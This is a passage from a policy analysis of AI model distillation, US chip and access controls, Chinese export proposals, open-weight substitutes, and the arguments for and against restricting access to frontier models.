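Besides rejecting the accusations and threatening countermeasures, China could restrict models that foreigners depend on. Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to the best of them, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts technology already public through open-source releases. The current plan would therefore not restrict the open-weight models that most foreign developers use.

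US chip controls restrict the same labs' access to computing power. Chinese labs had used data centres abroad to get round the ban on importing advanced chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on this remote access, which *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) mentions as part of a wider effort to close leaks. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they go to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

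Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to frontier models, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release still came equally close to the frontier at launch but arrived every 12 months instead of every six, Moonshot's lag would be six months longer just before each release and three months longer on average. That average increase is within the range of one to five months for distillation's whole contribution.

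Chip controls and limits on access to frontier models reinforce each other. A lab with fewer chips has more reason to distill frontier models, which is why FDD Action describes distillation as a loophole in the chip controls. If the lab can't distill, it needs more chips for the reinforcement learning that would replace distillation.

### What a follower could use instead

Open-weight models are the easiest substitute for restricted frontier models, because they run on the user's own machines, where nobody can monitor their use or cut off access. They also allow logit distillation and on-policy distillation, which a closed model's API does not.

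Access controls can't prevent distillation from models whose weights are freely available. US agencies list one of these, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, among the models that Moonshot allegedly distilled.

Open models are more useful as teachers to developers whose own models are weaker. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a very strong teacher for a university or a start-up, but it is no stronger than what Moonshot, its developer, already has. The best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. The leading Chinese labs can learn particular skills from each other, but no open model is months ahead of them, as the best closed US models are.

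A teacher model doesn't always have to be stronger than its student, so small and medium open models can replace closed ones for generating data in bulk. But they don't help much with tasks that no open model can yet solve.

For those tasks, a lab can pay human experts. If an expert charges $50 for a worked solution, replacing the Shanghai project's 10,750 examples would cost about $540,000, and a set as large as the 800,000 examples for R1's students would cost $40 million. Experts are therefore affordable for a few difficult skills but expensive as a general replacement. China's own data industry is weak, but the House report finds that American companies are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. Stopping them would require a separate restriction, which might be easier to enforce than blocking API accounts.

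The last substitute is more reinforcement learning. R1-Zero showed that this can work without examples from a teacher model when a program can check the answers. It needs more computing power than the other substitutes, so the new chip rule would restrict it most.

### Who else depends on other people's models

American companies also borrow from China. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports the results of a joint committee investigation that began in April with letters to companies including Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, and also examined Airbnb and DoorDash. The committees found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the US economy, and that much of this use is hard to track. Companies choose them because they are cheap, easy to adapt and close to the frontier. According to the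 report, no US open-weight model competes on both price and performance.

US labs also distill each other's models. Sokhansanj reports that Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". A rule against all distillation would therefore restrict American companies too.

Developers outside the United States and China often depend on models from both countries. The K2-Horizon team in Abu Dhabi, for example, used American and Chinese open-weight models as teachers. Stricter checks on Claude or GPT accounts would hardly have affected the team, but it would have lost its teachers if developers had stopped releasing open weights.

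Most countries can't avoid this dependence by building their own frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of a leading model rises by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that the US and China control about 90 percent of the relevant computing power. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guaranteed access, run models on their own machines and keep open-weight models as a hedge. They warn that this hedge carries political risk because it relies on companies in the US and China continuing to publish their weights.

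### The case for restriction

The main argument for restricting access is safety. Anthropic says that distilled models approach the frontier without matching safeguards, which could help people misuse them in biology or cybersecurity. It accuses Z.ai of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading US models. According to the House report, an American developer found Z.ai's newest open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks, five months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Anyone can remove the safeguards from such a model for a few thousand dollars of computing.

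However, users can remove the safeguards of any open-weight model, whether or not its developer used distillation to train it, so the argument depends on distillation making dangerous skills available sooner. Even a few months' delay could help a lot, because software companies could use the time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools.

Supporters also say that distillation discourages investment. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told Johnson (2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*) that he worries China can stay six to 12 months behind "for 5 to 10% of the spend". That would mean spending 10 to 20 times less, but distillation plausibly multiplies compute for a flagship by only about 1.5 to 3. Most of any such saving would have to come from elsewhere, such as published methods and lower pay. Moonshot's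 reported fears about losing chips also don't fit the idea that Chinese labs are choosing to hold back on investment.

### The case against broad restriction

The main objection is that nobody knows how much distillation contributes. The US agencies call it the core of the Chinese labs' strategy, while Sokhansanj notes that DeepSeek has strong models but had relatively few exchanges with Claude. He wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study whether distillation improves dangerous skills, and whether existing open-weight models could provide the same help. The study would cost little compared with the policies that depend on its findings.

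Broad definitions are another problem. 何 reports criticism that the main bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which companies write and change as they like, and that the public list could rest on the companies' own accusations. Critics suggest covering only cases that involve both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, publishing a summary of the evidence for each accusation, and protecting open-source work and safety research. These changes seem sensible because they would still cover the campaigns that Anthropic describes, but not a student who fine-tunes a small model on a few thousand answers.

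Restricting access would probably have a modest direct effect on academic research. Early academic models such as Alpaca relied on GPT outputs, but many recent projects use open-weight models as teachers instead. Researchers who study how frontier models reason lose more, because they can no longer see full reasoning traces. Libon and colleagues add that many providers have also restricted access to token probabilities.

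If small US labs can't use closed American models as teachers, the best ones left are mostly Chinese. Strict rules would therefore push American open-model developers towards data from Chinese models, while the House committees are calling for an American alternative to those models. US companies could ease this conflict by licensing their models' outputs to open-model projects they have vetted.

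Sokhansanj also argues that new property rights in model outputs would protect companies that learned from published research, open-source software and other people's writing. Several US developers face lawsuits over this. That is a good reason not to treat outputs as property, but it does not excuse the use of false accounts. Developers can address most of the fraud without a new property right by checking accounts better, hiding their models' reasoning and sharing warnings.

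The defences are too recent to have affected China's results. If copying takes the full 135 days, a lab that started collecting data on 31 August would launch its model in mid-January 2027. Chinese releases from then on should show whether less access slows progress, although the chip rule took effect in the same period and could also cause a slowdown.
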